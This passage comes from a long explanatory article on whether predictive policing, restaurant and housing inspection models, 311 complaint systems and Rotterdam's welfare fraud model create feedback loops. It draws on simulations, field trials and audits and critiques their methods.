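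It is also unsafe to assume which neighbourhoods those gaps favour. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and attacker were both Black, against 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. A forecast that relies on calls could therefore send too many officers to a Black neighbourhood because its residents call more often, or too few to a neighbourhood whose residents are afraid to call.

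### Three hundred simulated days in Baltimore

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) added patrols to the simulation and asked whether PredPol is worse than what police would do without it, which earlier studies had left open. The usual alternative is hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recent crime. The researchers modeled it with kernel density estimation, a standard way of smoothing past crimes into a map of where they are densest. They used two versions, one based on the previous month of crimes and one based on at least a year, as PredPol is.

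Their dataset holds 207,447 crimes that Baltimore recorded from 2019 to 2022. The simulation covers 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019, and works as follows:

1. On the first day, each method distributes officers according to the crimes already on file.
2. If there are k officers in the neighbourhood where a crime occurs, they detect it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p set to 0.5, one officer detects half of the crimes, two detect 75% and three detect 87.5%.
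3. In some settings, residents also report each crime with a probability of 40%.
4. Only detected and reported crimes enter the file that determines the next day's patrols.

Semsar and colleagues varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the source of the records (detections alone or detections plus residents' reports) and the type of crime (aggravated assault or all crimes). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

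PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings (87.5%). It also had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime in six settings, and the smallest gap in average police share in five. But its lead in accuracy did not last: by the final day, the hot-spot method with the longer history detected the most crime in six settings. PredPol's allocation also became less fair more often than the alternatives, as this count of settings shows:

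| What got worse over the 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in average police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The first row covers two measures, officer numbers and officers relative to crime, which gave the same counts. Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol in most settings. A city that tried all three methods for a few months might reasonably choose PredPol and later regret it, although 300 days is too short to tell.

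The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol's patrols drifted mostly towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. In the latter case, the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Some racial gaps therefore narrowed only because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods towards the other's, and those gaps might have widened again in a longer simulation.

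Semsar and colleagues also discuss an earlier simulation by Chapman and others, who scattered artificial crimes at random over a map. PredPol produced clear hot spots within 48 simulated days with feedback from patrols, and none without it. That suggests the loop can create a pattern in random data. Semsar and colleagues object that officers went only to the ten highest-ranked areas, so some areas would have stood out under any ranking.

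### Recorded crime as the truth

The Baltimore simulation treats the city's records as a complete list of its crimes. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that the records are incomplete, which changes what their results mean. If two neighbourhoods had 100 crimes each, police might record 60 in one and 30 in the other. A system that sent two thirds of its officers to the first neighbourhood would then look proportionate, and the 70 unrecorded crimes in the second would not count against its accuracy.

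The study therefore compares patrols with the city's crime records, but doesn't test how closely those records match actual crime. A neighbourhood counts as over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of recorded crime. If people in Canton report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer than people elsewhere do, some of its apparent over-policing would disappear when measured against actual crime.

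The 40% reporting rate creates two further problems, with opposing effects. The rate comes from national figures on the share of crimes that victims report, but the simulation applies it to crimes the police already knew about. Residents must have reported many of these, so a real system would have recorded more of them without a patrol, and the simulated one probably relies too heavily on patrols. The rate is also the same in every neighbourhood, which removes the kind of error that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

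More data of the same kind would not show whether predictive policing has produced the loop. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes auditing crime records by comparing similar areas, but cautions that a discrepancy in reporting is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

### The trial in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested PredPol's forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, and were asked to patrol them when they had free time on shift. The map came from either the algorithm or one of the division's crime analysts, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which.

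*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the 249 days with the algorithm's map and the 261 days with the analyst's. Akpinar and colleagues describe the study as the work of researchers affiliated with PredPol. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on the algorithm's days in the third.

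Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in North Hollywood (5.6% with the algorithm and 7.0% without it) and Southwest (10.7% with and 10.3% without). In Foothill, they were lower with the algorithm (8.5% with and 14.9% without).

The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's did not immediately change the racial mix of arrests. It provides little evidence about a loop, mainly because days with either map added to the same records. An analyst drawing Tuesday's map could use what officers had recorded on Monday while using the algorithm's map. If patrols had slowly inflated one neighbourhood's record, both maps could have shifted towards that neighbourhood, and comparing them would not have revealed the drift. To detect it, a city would need to keep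 the records separate, for example by using the algorithm in some divisions for years and not in others.

Using arrests as the outcome is another obstacle. The algorithm learned from reports of property crime, not from arrests, so its forecasts could have drifted while the racial mix of arrests stayed the same. The department also makes an arrest in only about 24,000 of its roughly 1.5 million contacts with the public each year. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops or searches, though they think it unlikely that these rose without affecting arrests. They also note that they cannot tell from their comparison whether arrests were biased under both maps, and they are more pessimistic about forecasts that use arrests or crimes that police record at their own discretion.

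### Where officers actually went

By 2019, every Los Angeles police area could use PredPol, though only for car theft and theft from cars. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined the tracking data for January of that year. Police vehicles made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol boxes and spent about 1,293 hours there, just over three minutes per visit. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police facility. Across PredPol and another location-based programme, much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or just driving through, and officers seemed to initiate very little activity in these places.

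The department had two systems for recording patrol time, and they gave very different totals. In the Devonshire area, one logged 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. In Harbor, the first logged 9 hours and the second 373, so the number of incidents per patrol hour would change about 40-fold depending on which log was used. The correction that Ensign and colleagues derived from the urn model requires a department to know how much it patrolled each area, so this discrepancy undermines it.

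Plainfield, New Jersey, also bought forecasts from PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), but few officers followed them. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) compared 23,760 forecasts from 2018 with the city's crime reports and patrol logs. A patrol was in the predicted box during the predicted shift for only 129 of the forecasts, and police officials said even those were coincidences.

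The Markup excluded forecasts that coincided with a police patrol, because the patrol might have prevented the crime. Of the remaining 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6% matched a reported crime. For burglary, the figure was about 0.1%. Most of the forecasts had to fail, since the city recorded only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in the whole period. The share of crimes that the software forecast is therefore a fairer measure. That share was also poor, at 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults and eight of 116 burglaries.

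Plainfield's forecasts could not create a feedback loop because police did not use them to direct patrols. For the question of a loop, this matters more than the crimes the forecasts missed. A study that relied only on the purchase contract and the forecasts would not have shown that officers weren't patrolling the predicted areas. The Markup had forecasts for 38 jurisdictions, but only Plainfield supplied patrol logs covering a long enough period to check whether officers followed the forecasts.

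### The end of PredPol in Los Angeles and its successors

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. In a memo of 15 April, the police department attributed the decision to the city's finances and the pandemic, which had led to a freeze on new contracts, BuzzFeed News reported. The Inspector General had found a year earlier that the department received the software free, but Police Chief Michel Moore now cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software and organised a letter from 450 academics, credited its own pressure. Either account may be partly right, but the department did not claim to have found a feedback loop.

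Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter and best known for its gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought the prediction model's source code.

There seems to be no public list of the cities that used place-based forecasts in 2025 and 2026, so the extent of current use is unknown. In June 2026, SoundThinking's website quoted a police chief in South Bend, Indiana, who said that the department directs its officers with the company's ResourceRouter software and tracks in real time whether they complete their patrols. This is a customer's endorsement on a sales page, but it suggests that officers in South Bend follow the forecasts more closely than those in Plainfield did. Semsar and colleagues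 also write that Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018.

According to ShotSpotter's *Smarter Patrol Starts Here*, ResourceRouter forecasts only major crimes, such as gunfire, robbery and car theft, and leaves out crimes prone to enforcement bias. If the company applies this rule as stated, it would prevent much of the feedback that Lum and Isaac simulated, but it would not correct for under-reporting.

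A city that has given up forecasting software may still have a feedback loop, since conventional hot-spot policing relies on the same records. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a largely favourable overview from July 2026, describes predictive policing in its most transparent form as a natural extension of the hot-spot approach. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which used PredPol for a time, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

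### Which links in the loop have researchers observed?

The four questions from the invented inspection office separate what happened in these cities from what researchers assumed:

| Question | Deployed systems | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Does the forecast decide where police look? | In part in Los Angeles, hardly at all in Plainfield | Assumed in Oakland's second run and in Baltimore |
| Do officers record what they find there? | They can, but there is little sign that forecasts lead to extra records | Assumed: 20% more crime in Oakland, the detection formula in Baltimore |
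| Do those records shape later forecasts? | Forecasts use police records, but the share that patrols add is unknown | Built into both |
| Do unexamined crimes stay out of the file? | Some do, since many victims never call the police | Entirely in Baltimore's settings without reports, partly in the others |

The second link has the weakest support. The Markup compared forecasts with arrests in 11 departments and found that predicted areas had the same arrest rate on days when the software forecast a crime there as on other days. Akpinar and colleagues report that police made four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols during a trial in Pittsburgh that used different forecasting models. Serious violent crime in the targeted places fell by 24% to 34%. Police can record a crime they discover without making an arrest, but patrols like these would still add very little to the data.

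If patrols prevent crime, as the Pittsburgh result suggests, the loop may balance itself. Fewer victims call, the forecast for the area falls and officers move elsewhere, until crime returns and the calls resume. None of the simulations of Oakland, Bogotá or Baltimore includes deterrence. Deterrence also makes forecasts hard to check, because a quiet night in a patrolled area could mean the forecast was wrong or the patrol worked.

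Evidence on the third link is missing mainly because of how police keep records. Plainfield's crime reports, for example, do not show whether an officer found the incident or a resident reported it. Without that detail, nobody can measure how much a forecast depends on earlier patrols.

The evidence does not show a complete loop in any deployed place-based system, or rule one out. The risk depends heavily on the type of crime. A loop is unlikely to grow much with car theft, because owners usually have reason to report it whether or not an officer is nearby. It is much more plausible with drug possession and other offences that police record mainly when they go looking for them.

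The clearest loop in the Los Angeles material is in the police's own rules, and it concerned people instead of places. Under Operation LASER, a programme against gun violence, analysts scored people by their criminal history and listed at least 12 "Chronic Offenders" in each participating area. Officers received bulletins about them, partly as a list of people to seek out. A person's score rose by one point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years, which staff explained as a recorded interview in which a gun had played a part. On paper, the answer to all four questions is yes: the score directed officers to a person, they recorded the encounter, the record could raise the score, and people police never stopped earned no such points.

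The Inspector General found that most people on the lists had few or no contacts with the police, who often reported being unable to find them. The department later proposed dropping police contacts from the selection criteria.

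## Do inspections and complaint services reinforce their own blind spots?

Restaurant inspectors file a report after every visit, even if they find no violation, whereas police records rarely show how many patrols found nothing. Researchers can therefore compare a forecast with the results of every inspection. This is especially easy in Chicago, which began using a model to schedule restaurant inspections in 2015 and published the model's code and training data.

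### Chicago's restaurant model

Chicago's Department of Public Health is responsible for more than 15,000 food businesses. Most get two unannounced routine inspections a year, and lower-risk ones get one every year or two. Inspectors check for 14 "critical" violations, which pose an immediate health hazard (such as food stored at the wrong temperature), and for less serious ones. The model estimates each restaurant's chance of a critical violation, so that inspectors can visit those with the highest chance early in each round.

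*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent analysis of the model. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. City staff and outside data scientists fitted it to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, of which 14.1% found a critical violation. Ten of its 16 variables describe the restaurant and its surroundings, such as earlier violations, the time since the last inspection, the age of the business, the day's temperature, and the number of burglaries and sanitation complaints nearby. The other six indicate which group of inspectors last visited the restaurant.

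The inspector groups had the largest weights. To keep individual inspectors anonymous, the city had sorted them into six groups according to how readily they cited critical violations, and named each group after a colour:

| Inspector group | Inspections in the training data | Share with a critical violation | Coefficient | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 1.555 | 4.7 |
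| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 0.950 | 2.6 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 0.202 | 1.2 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 | 0.5 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 | 0.3 |

Suppose the other variables give a restaurant a 10% chance of a critical violation. The model raises this to 34% if a Purple inspector came last and lowers it to 3% if a Brown inspector did. A critical violation at the previous inspection has less effect. It multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by at most about 1.5, which would raise the 10% chance to about 14%. In the city's two-month test, the model placed all 99 restaurants that Purple inspectors had last visited among the first 234 of 1,637 inspections. Inspectors found no critical violation at 56 of those 99.

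Purple inspectors might be stricter, or they might visit worse restaurants. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, separated these explanations by looking at restaurants that more than one group had inspected. The Purple group still cited critical violations in 40.2% of inspections there and the Brown group in 2.5%, almost the same as their overall rates. The gap therefore comes mainly from the inspectors. But Brown inspectors don't necessarily overlook hazards, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, an inspector has discretion to help an owner fix a problem during the visit instead of citing it.

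Kannan and colleagues take the inspector variables to show who made the previous visit, while Singh and colleagues take them to show who will make the next one. The test results fit the second reading well. Of the 99 restaurants, 43% had a critical violation, which is close to the Purple inspectors' rate and would be surprising if inspectors from several groups had made the new visits. The results would also fit the first reading if the same inspectors usually return to the same restaurants. The feedback loop depends on which reading is right, because a strict inspector moves a restaurant's next inspection forward even if she finds nothing if the variables describe the previous visit, whereas the model simply puts strict inspectors' appointments first if they describe the next one.

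### How much did the model help?

The city evaluated the approach in a simulation, reordering 1,637 real inspections from September and October 2014 by predicted risk while keeping the number of visits each day the same. Inspectors would have reached restaurants with critical violations an average of 7.4 days earlier. About 69% of these restaurants fell in the first half of the new schedule, compared with about 50% expected from a random order. The effect varied between restaurants, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and inspectors would have reached some restaurants with critical violations later than they actually did.

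This calculation assumes that a restaurant would have had the same result on any other day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubt this for food temperature violations. They studied 8,783 inspections at the 51 most common restaurant chains and found that these violations increased with the average monthly temperature. So a restaurant that failed in October might also have failed in September, but one that failed in September might have passed in October.

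The simulation also kept the same inspector for each visit, which Singh and colleagues note is hard in practice. If all the Purple inspections came first, Purple inspectors would have far too much work at the start, while other inspectors waited, and nothing to do later. If the other inspectors took over some of those visits, they would probably cite fewer violations. Part of the seven-day gain may therefore be impossible to achieve. Another part may come from bringing forward the visits of inspectors who cite more violations, rather than from reaching the most dangerous kitchens sooner.

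Kannan and colleagues looked for effects after the launch by comparing citation rates before and after January 2015, using records of 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint inspections. They reasoned that if the model led inspectors to problems earlier, customers would have fewer left to complain about, so citation rates in complaint inspections should stay level or fall. But the rates rose in both kinds of inspection. City staff thought this might be due to changes they had made to the inspection programme after feedback from the state health department.

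The higher citation rate in routine inspections is poor evidence that the model succeeded, because the rate also rose in inspections that the model did not schedule. But this doesn't show that the model failed. If inspectors became stricter in 2015, they would have cited more violations everywhere, which could hide a real benefit.

Any benefit would also have been uneven. Singh and colleagues repeated the simulation over 16 periods of 60 days and compared nine regions of Chicago. Under the original schedule, inspectors found critical violations at about the same time in every region. Under the model's schedule, they found them at least ten days later than the city average in two regions, because inspectors tend to work in particular areas. The Purple group made 493 inspections on the Far North Side and none on the Northwest or Southwest Side, where the Brown group made 856. Differences by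 race and income were small, although the researchers are not sure their method could measure them well.

Removing the inspector variables from the model did not solve the problem, because other variables that correlate with the inspector groups partly took their place. Keeping the model but ranking each group's inspections separately worked better, so that Purple inspections were ranked only against other Purple inspections.

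### Why Chicago's loop stays small

Chicago's system meets some of the conditions for a feedback loop. A violation recorded at one inspection raises the restaurant's score for the next, even if nobody retrains the model. But the score affects only the timing of inspections. A low-scoring restaurant still gets its routine visit, so the city keeps collecting evidence that could correct the score. This is the main difference from the invented housing office, where a low score kept most inspectors out of Harbour. Kannan and colleagues also conclude that the risk of a loop is lower because the department inspects every establishment.

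An error can still last for several rounds. A restaurant with a strict inspector may get a citation, then an early visit from the same inspector, then another citation. But in a two-month schedule, this changes the date of the visit by weeks at most. Inspectors' discretion may create another loop. They don't see the risk scores, but Kannan and colleagues suggest that they could guess that a restaurant scheduled early is a priority and judge it more harshly. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

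Kannan and colleagues presented their findings to the city and recommended that it stop using the inspector groups as a predictor. It is unclear whether Chicago did so. The city had to reconsider the model anyway, because in July 2018 it adopted a new food code that replaced the three categories of violation. When the analysis appeared in 2019, there was only about a year of results under the new code. That was too little for a model that relies on earlier violations, because restaurants can go up to two years between inspections. The researchers suggested translating the old violation codes into the new ones.

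### When the score affects how often inspectors come

Housing inspections in San José, California, leave more room for a feedback loop. The city is responsible for over 4,500 properties with three or more homes, from apartment buildings to hotels. It places each property in a tier and inspects riskier tiers more often and more thoroughly, but it reviews the tiers only every three to six years. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) describe a model they developed with the city to replace this slow process. The model uses information such as past violations, building permits, house prices and census data to predict whether an inspection would find a serious violation.

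On historical data, the model's precision (the share of selected properties that had a violation) was 30% higher than the tier system's. The wording suggests a relative increase. In that case, if 50 of every 100 properties selected by the tier system had violations, 65 of every 100 selected by the model would. Lamba and colleagues write that a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed the model's accuracy, but they give no figures.

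A field trial is better evidence than a test on old records, because inspectors visit properties that the model has chosen. But, as with the towers and terraces, the trial reveals a blind spot only if inspectors also visit properties with low scores. Lamba and colleagues do not describe how the city chose properties for the trial. San José inspects every property eventually, but a dangerous building in the safest tier could wait years for the visit that reveals the model's mistake. It is unclear whether the city continued to use the model after 2017.

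Even when a city inspects every business, conditions can change between visits. In *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026) used records from Santa Clara County, which includes San José, to test a score based on a business's last inspection. The score had flagged none of the eight restaurants they examined that the county had closed because of vermin, which they call a structural limit of inspection history.

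That conclusion is too broad, because the result depends on their scoring formula. In that formula, a bad inspection counts for less as time passes, and only a new inspection or customer review can raise the score. If a restaurant starts below the threshold for an inspection, its inspection history alone can never push it above. Chicago's model instead raises a restaurant's estimated risk as the time since its last inspection grows.

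When Bhat and colleagues added online reviews written since the last inspection, the score flagged seven of the eight restaurants that closed, on average 117 days before closure. It also flagged two or three of the comparison restaurants, depending on how much weight it gave to a single review. Eight closures are far too few to show how well this works elsewhere, but the idea is still useful because reviews provide information that doesn't depend on where inspectors went. Between November 2016 and March 2017, Chicago tried a similar system called FINDER, which flags restaurants whose visitors later search Google for symptoms of food poisoning. According to Kannan and colleagues, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found a critical violation, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. However, FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, while the routine programme had to cover all restaurants.

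These signals depend on what customers notice and write down. Complaint services have the same weakness on a much larger scale.

### What does it mean when nobody complains?

New Yorkers send more than three million reports a year to 311, the city's service for non-emergency problems. A street may have a fallen branch even if nobody has reported one. After Hurricane Ida in September 2021, the city received reports of street flooding from only 177 of its 2,221 census tracts in roughly the first four hours, and then from 346 tracts during the rest of the week.

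*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses reports from neighbouring census tracts to estimate whether a tract with no reports has flooded. Floods tend to affect adjacent areas, so the tract has probably flooded if residents of the surrounding tracts reported flooding, and probably hasn't if they didn't. The model predicted later reports better than methods that did not account for under-reporting. It also estimated that people were more likely to report a flood in tracts with more residents, a higher share of white residents and more owner-occupied homes. The approach works less well for problems that don't spread to the neighbours, such as a broken boiler.

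Collecting complaints for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that counting the different problems reported can't show how readily people report them. In an invented example, every pothole in two neighbourhoods, Elm and Oak, lasts 30 days, and residents report it independently of one another at a constant average rate. The chance that at least one person reports a pothole is then 1 − e^(−rate × 30).

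| In one year | Elm | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 100 | 30 |
| Reports per pothole per day | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Chance that anyone reports a given pothole | 26% | 88% |
| Different potholes reported | 26 | 26 |
| All reports | 30 | 63 |
| Repeat reports | 4 | 37 |

Elm has more than three times as many potholes as Oak, but the city learns of 26 in each neighbourhood and might conclude that their streets are in the same condition. It can tell only from the repeat reports that people in Oak are much quicker to call.

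### Estimating how quickly people report

Liu and colleagues turned this observation into a method for measuring reporting speed:

1. Start the clock when the first report arrives, since this is the earliest time at which the city knows that the problem exists.
2. Stop it when the city inspects the problem or starts work on it, or after a fixed maximum, which is 100 days in the main analysis.
3. Count the further reports that arrive in between.
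4. Add up these reports for all similar problems and divide by the total number of days.

For example, three fallen branches wait 20, 5 and 15 days for an inspector after they are first reported. Residents send three further reports about the first branch, none about the second and one about the third. That makes four reports in 40 days, or 0.1 a day. If people report at the same rate before the first report as after it, the average wait for the first report is 1/0.1 = 10 days. About 37% of branches would still be unreported after 10 days, and 5% after 30.

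The calculation requires the city to record which reports concern the same problem, but nobody needs to know when the branches fell or how many there were. The rule for ending the observation period also matters. If researchers always ended it just before the second report, they would count zero further reports every time.

Reports must also be independent, so the method suits problems in public places, which people can come across separately. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private problems, such as bedbugs in an apartment, because the people affected are likely to talk to each other. Some requests, such as asking the city to plant a tree, also rarely attract a second report. The main New York model allows for this by treating about two thirds of incidents as cases that could produce only one report. The results were similar without this adjustment, but the exact delays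 depend on such choices.

### Reporting gaps in New York and Chicago

The New York analysis covers 223,416 requests about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The Parks Department shared anonymised caller details, so that the researchers could remove repeat reports from the same person. The estimated average wait for the first report about a tree of average size was about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan:

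| Type of problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Reporting rates differed by as much as three to one between smaller areas. People tended to report faster in densely populated areas and in those with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. But each characteristic explains only a little of the difference. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of white residents was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. A city that adjusted only for race or income would therefore miss much of the difference between neighbourhoods.

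Delays in reporting add to delays in service. Liu and colleagues estimated the total time from the start of a problem to its repair for the trees that inspectors rated most dangerous. The city typically resolved these cases within two days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. The department also gives priority to problems with more reports, so a neighbourhood where few people call can wait longer both before and after a problem is reported.

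Liu and colleagues tested the estimates using a storm, which damages many trees at a known time. When Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, the Parks Department received 15,266 requests, compared with about 200 on an average day. The researchers compared the predicted reporting delays with the time between noon that day and each report. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing groups of problems than at estimating when a particular tree fell. The test included only damage reported within ten days, so it can't show how much damage was never reported.

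For Chicago, the researchers used 949,352 requests about potholes, broken street lights, open fire hydrants and similar problems, made to the city's transportation and water departments from March 2019 to July 2022. People reported open hydrants fastest, and reporting speed again varied widely between neighbourhoods. As in New York, reporting was faster in dense areas and slower in those with a higher share of Black residents, but some other demographic patterns differed. A correction based on New York's demographic patterns could therefore introduce errors in Chicago.

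The Chicago data also show why it's important to divide the number of reports by the time a problem stays open. Broken street lights attracted an average of 1.84 reports each, while requests to repair most kinds of street sign attracted 1.05. But the city typically took almost ten days to complete a street light request, and it recorded sign requests as complete within minutes, which left hardly any time for a second report. The lower average therefore doesn't prove that people care less about signs.

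### How a complaint model inherits the gap

In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) studied models that sort complaints to New York's Department of Buildings about boilers, elevators, heating, scaffolding and other hazards. The models use reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards which action to choose for each complaint, such as sending an inspector immediately, grouping the complaint with others or deferring it. The researchers tested the models only on past records and in simulations.

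Repeated complaints and neighbourhood statistics predicted violations better than the total number of complaints did. Relying on repeated complaints can disadvantage areas where people report slowly. In the pothole example, a model that uses repeated complaints would prioritise Oak, with 37 repeats, over Elm, with four, although Elm has more potholes.

Under-reporting can also distort a test of whether the model is fair. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 dangerous boilers. Residents complain about 80 of them in one neighbourhood and 40 in the other, and the department treats half of each neighbourhood's complaints as urgent. The share of complaints treated as urgent is equal, but 40 dangerous boilers get urgent attention in the first neighbourhood and only 20 in the second.

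Aldridge and colleagues report that the department's current rules correctly escalate fewer complaints from poorer areas, and from areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even relative to the number of complaints those areas file. They do not say how large these gaps are. When they rewarded one of their models for treating income groups equally, it came close to doing so and handled about 4% to 7% fewer complaints. Another model, trained without this reward, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

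The paper also proposes a correction for under-reporting, based on the work of Liu and colleagues, but its formula seems to reverse their method. It calculates the tendency to report as one minus the share of complaints that are repeats. An area with many repeats therefore counts as one where people rarely report, although repeats are a sign that they report readily. For the potholes, the formula would estimate about 35 in Elm and 150 in Oak, instead of the true numbers of 100 and 30. It also doesn't account for how long each problem remained open.

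It is unclear whether this affected the results, because the paper describes the correction as a step before training but later lists it as the most important future extension. Even the original method would be doubtful for boilers and heating, since tenants of the same building can easily discuss a problem before anyone calls.

For elevator complaints, the department's existing rule scored better than any of the trained models. For general housing complaints, the models performed poorly on 2020 records that were not used in training, and the researchers advise against using them without further tests. The study illustrates how a complaint model can inherit under-reporting, but it is weak evidence that this approach would fix it.

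### Does poor service lead to fewer complaints?

As with the crime reports in Bogotá, under-reporting alone creates an error but no feedback loop. A loop can arise if the city learns only from the complaints it investigates. When a model defers a complaint about a dangerous boiler, no inspector records the defect, and the next model may learn that similar complaints are harmless. Aldridge and colleagues describe this risk and conclude that systems without a fairness goal make service less equal with each round of retraining. The mechanism is plausible as another case of selective labels, but they did not measure it over repeated rounds. In the one comparison they report, service was more equal under a model without a fairness reward than under the department's current rules.

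Poor service would also close the loop if it discouraged people from reporting the next problem. Both New York studies offer little evidence of this. Tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn told Aldridge and colleagues that they were frustrated when the city acknowledged a complaint but took no visible action. Some tenants may plausibly stop reporting problems as a result, but frustration might also lead tenants to call more often.

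The tree data do not show a simple link between slow service and slow reporting. Liu and colleagues found that people in the Bronx reported tree problems faster than people in Brooklyn, although the city took longer to inspect and repair the most dangerous trees in the Bronx. The boroughs differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of slow service on how quickly individual residents report problems.

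Researchers could better test whether slow responses discourage reporting by following people after their first complaint. Some people get a slow response for reasons unrelated to their neighbourhood, such as an inspector's illness. Researchers could check whether these people are less likely to report the next problem than those who got a quick response. Counting calls from a street isn't enough, because calls fall both when residents lose faith in the city and when the city repairs the street.

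## What happens when the system chooses which people to investigate?

In Chicago, even a restaurant with a low score gets a routine inspection, and a visit that finds nothing does the owner little harm. Welfare and child-protection agencies, however, investigate only some of the people they could, and an investigation can harm even someone who has done nothing wrong. Officials may read a claimant's bank statements, search her home or question her child's teacher.

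An investigation also leaves a record, which can make another investigation more likely. Imagine a child-protection office that gives a family one point for every earlier investigation and, when it is busy, responds first to families with more points. The Greens and the Browns treat their children equally well. An angry neighbour reports the Greens twice, and the office investigates both times and finds nothing. A year later, when the office is busy, a school reports a bruise on a child in each family. The Greens have two points and the Browns have none, so the office investigates the Greens, which gives them a third point.

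As with Chicago's restaurants, this loop doesn't require retraining, because the record changes even if the formula doesn't. A second loop starts if the office also trains the next model on the results of its investigations. The Browns then supply no evidence, whether their child is safe or in danger. Police forecasts can at least use calls from victims in places where no officer went, but undeclared income or a hidden injury may have no witness who would report it.

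### How Rotterdam trained its fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, the city ranked them with a model it had built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. Each year, it selected an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

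Rotterdam's model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns a value at the end. Training adds the trees one at a time, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model had 500 trees and converted the total of their values into a score between 0 and 1.

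The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label included unintentional mistakes. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of welfare recipients. The rate was higher in the training data because investigators had chosen many of those people for a reason, such as an anonymous tip or a themed investigation (for example, of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood).

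Lighthouse Reports points out that how people are selected for investigation can create a false pattern. Suppose women enter the data mostly through tips, which uncover a violation in 60% of cases, and men mostly through themed investigations, which uncover one in 30% of cases. The model will associate being a woman with fraud, even if women and men break the rules equally often.

Rotterdam retrained the model every year and told Lighthouse Reports that the training data combined the results of random checks, themed investigations and investigations the model had prompted. The model's choices therefore helped determine the training data for later versions, creating a feedback loop that researchers could only assume in their simulations of policing.

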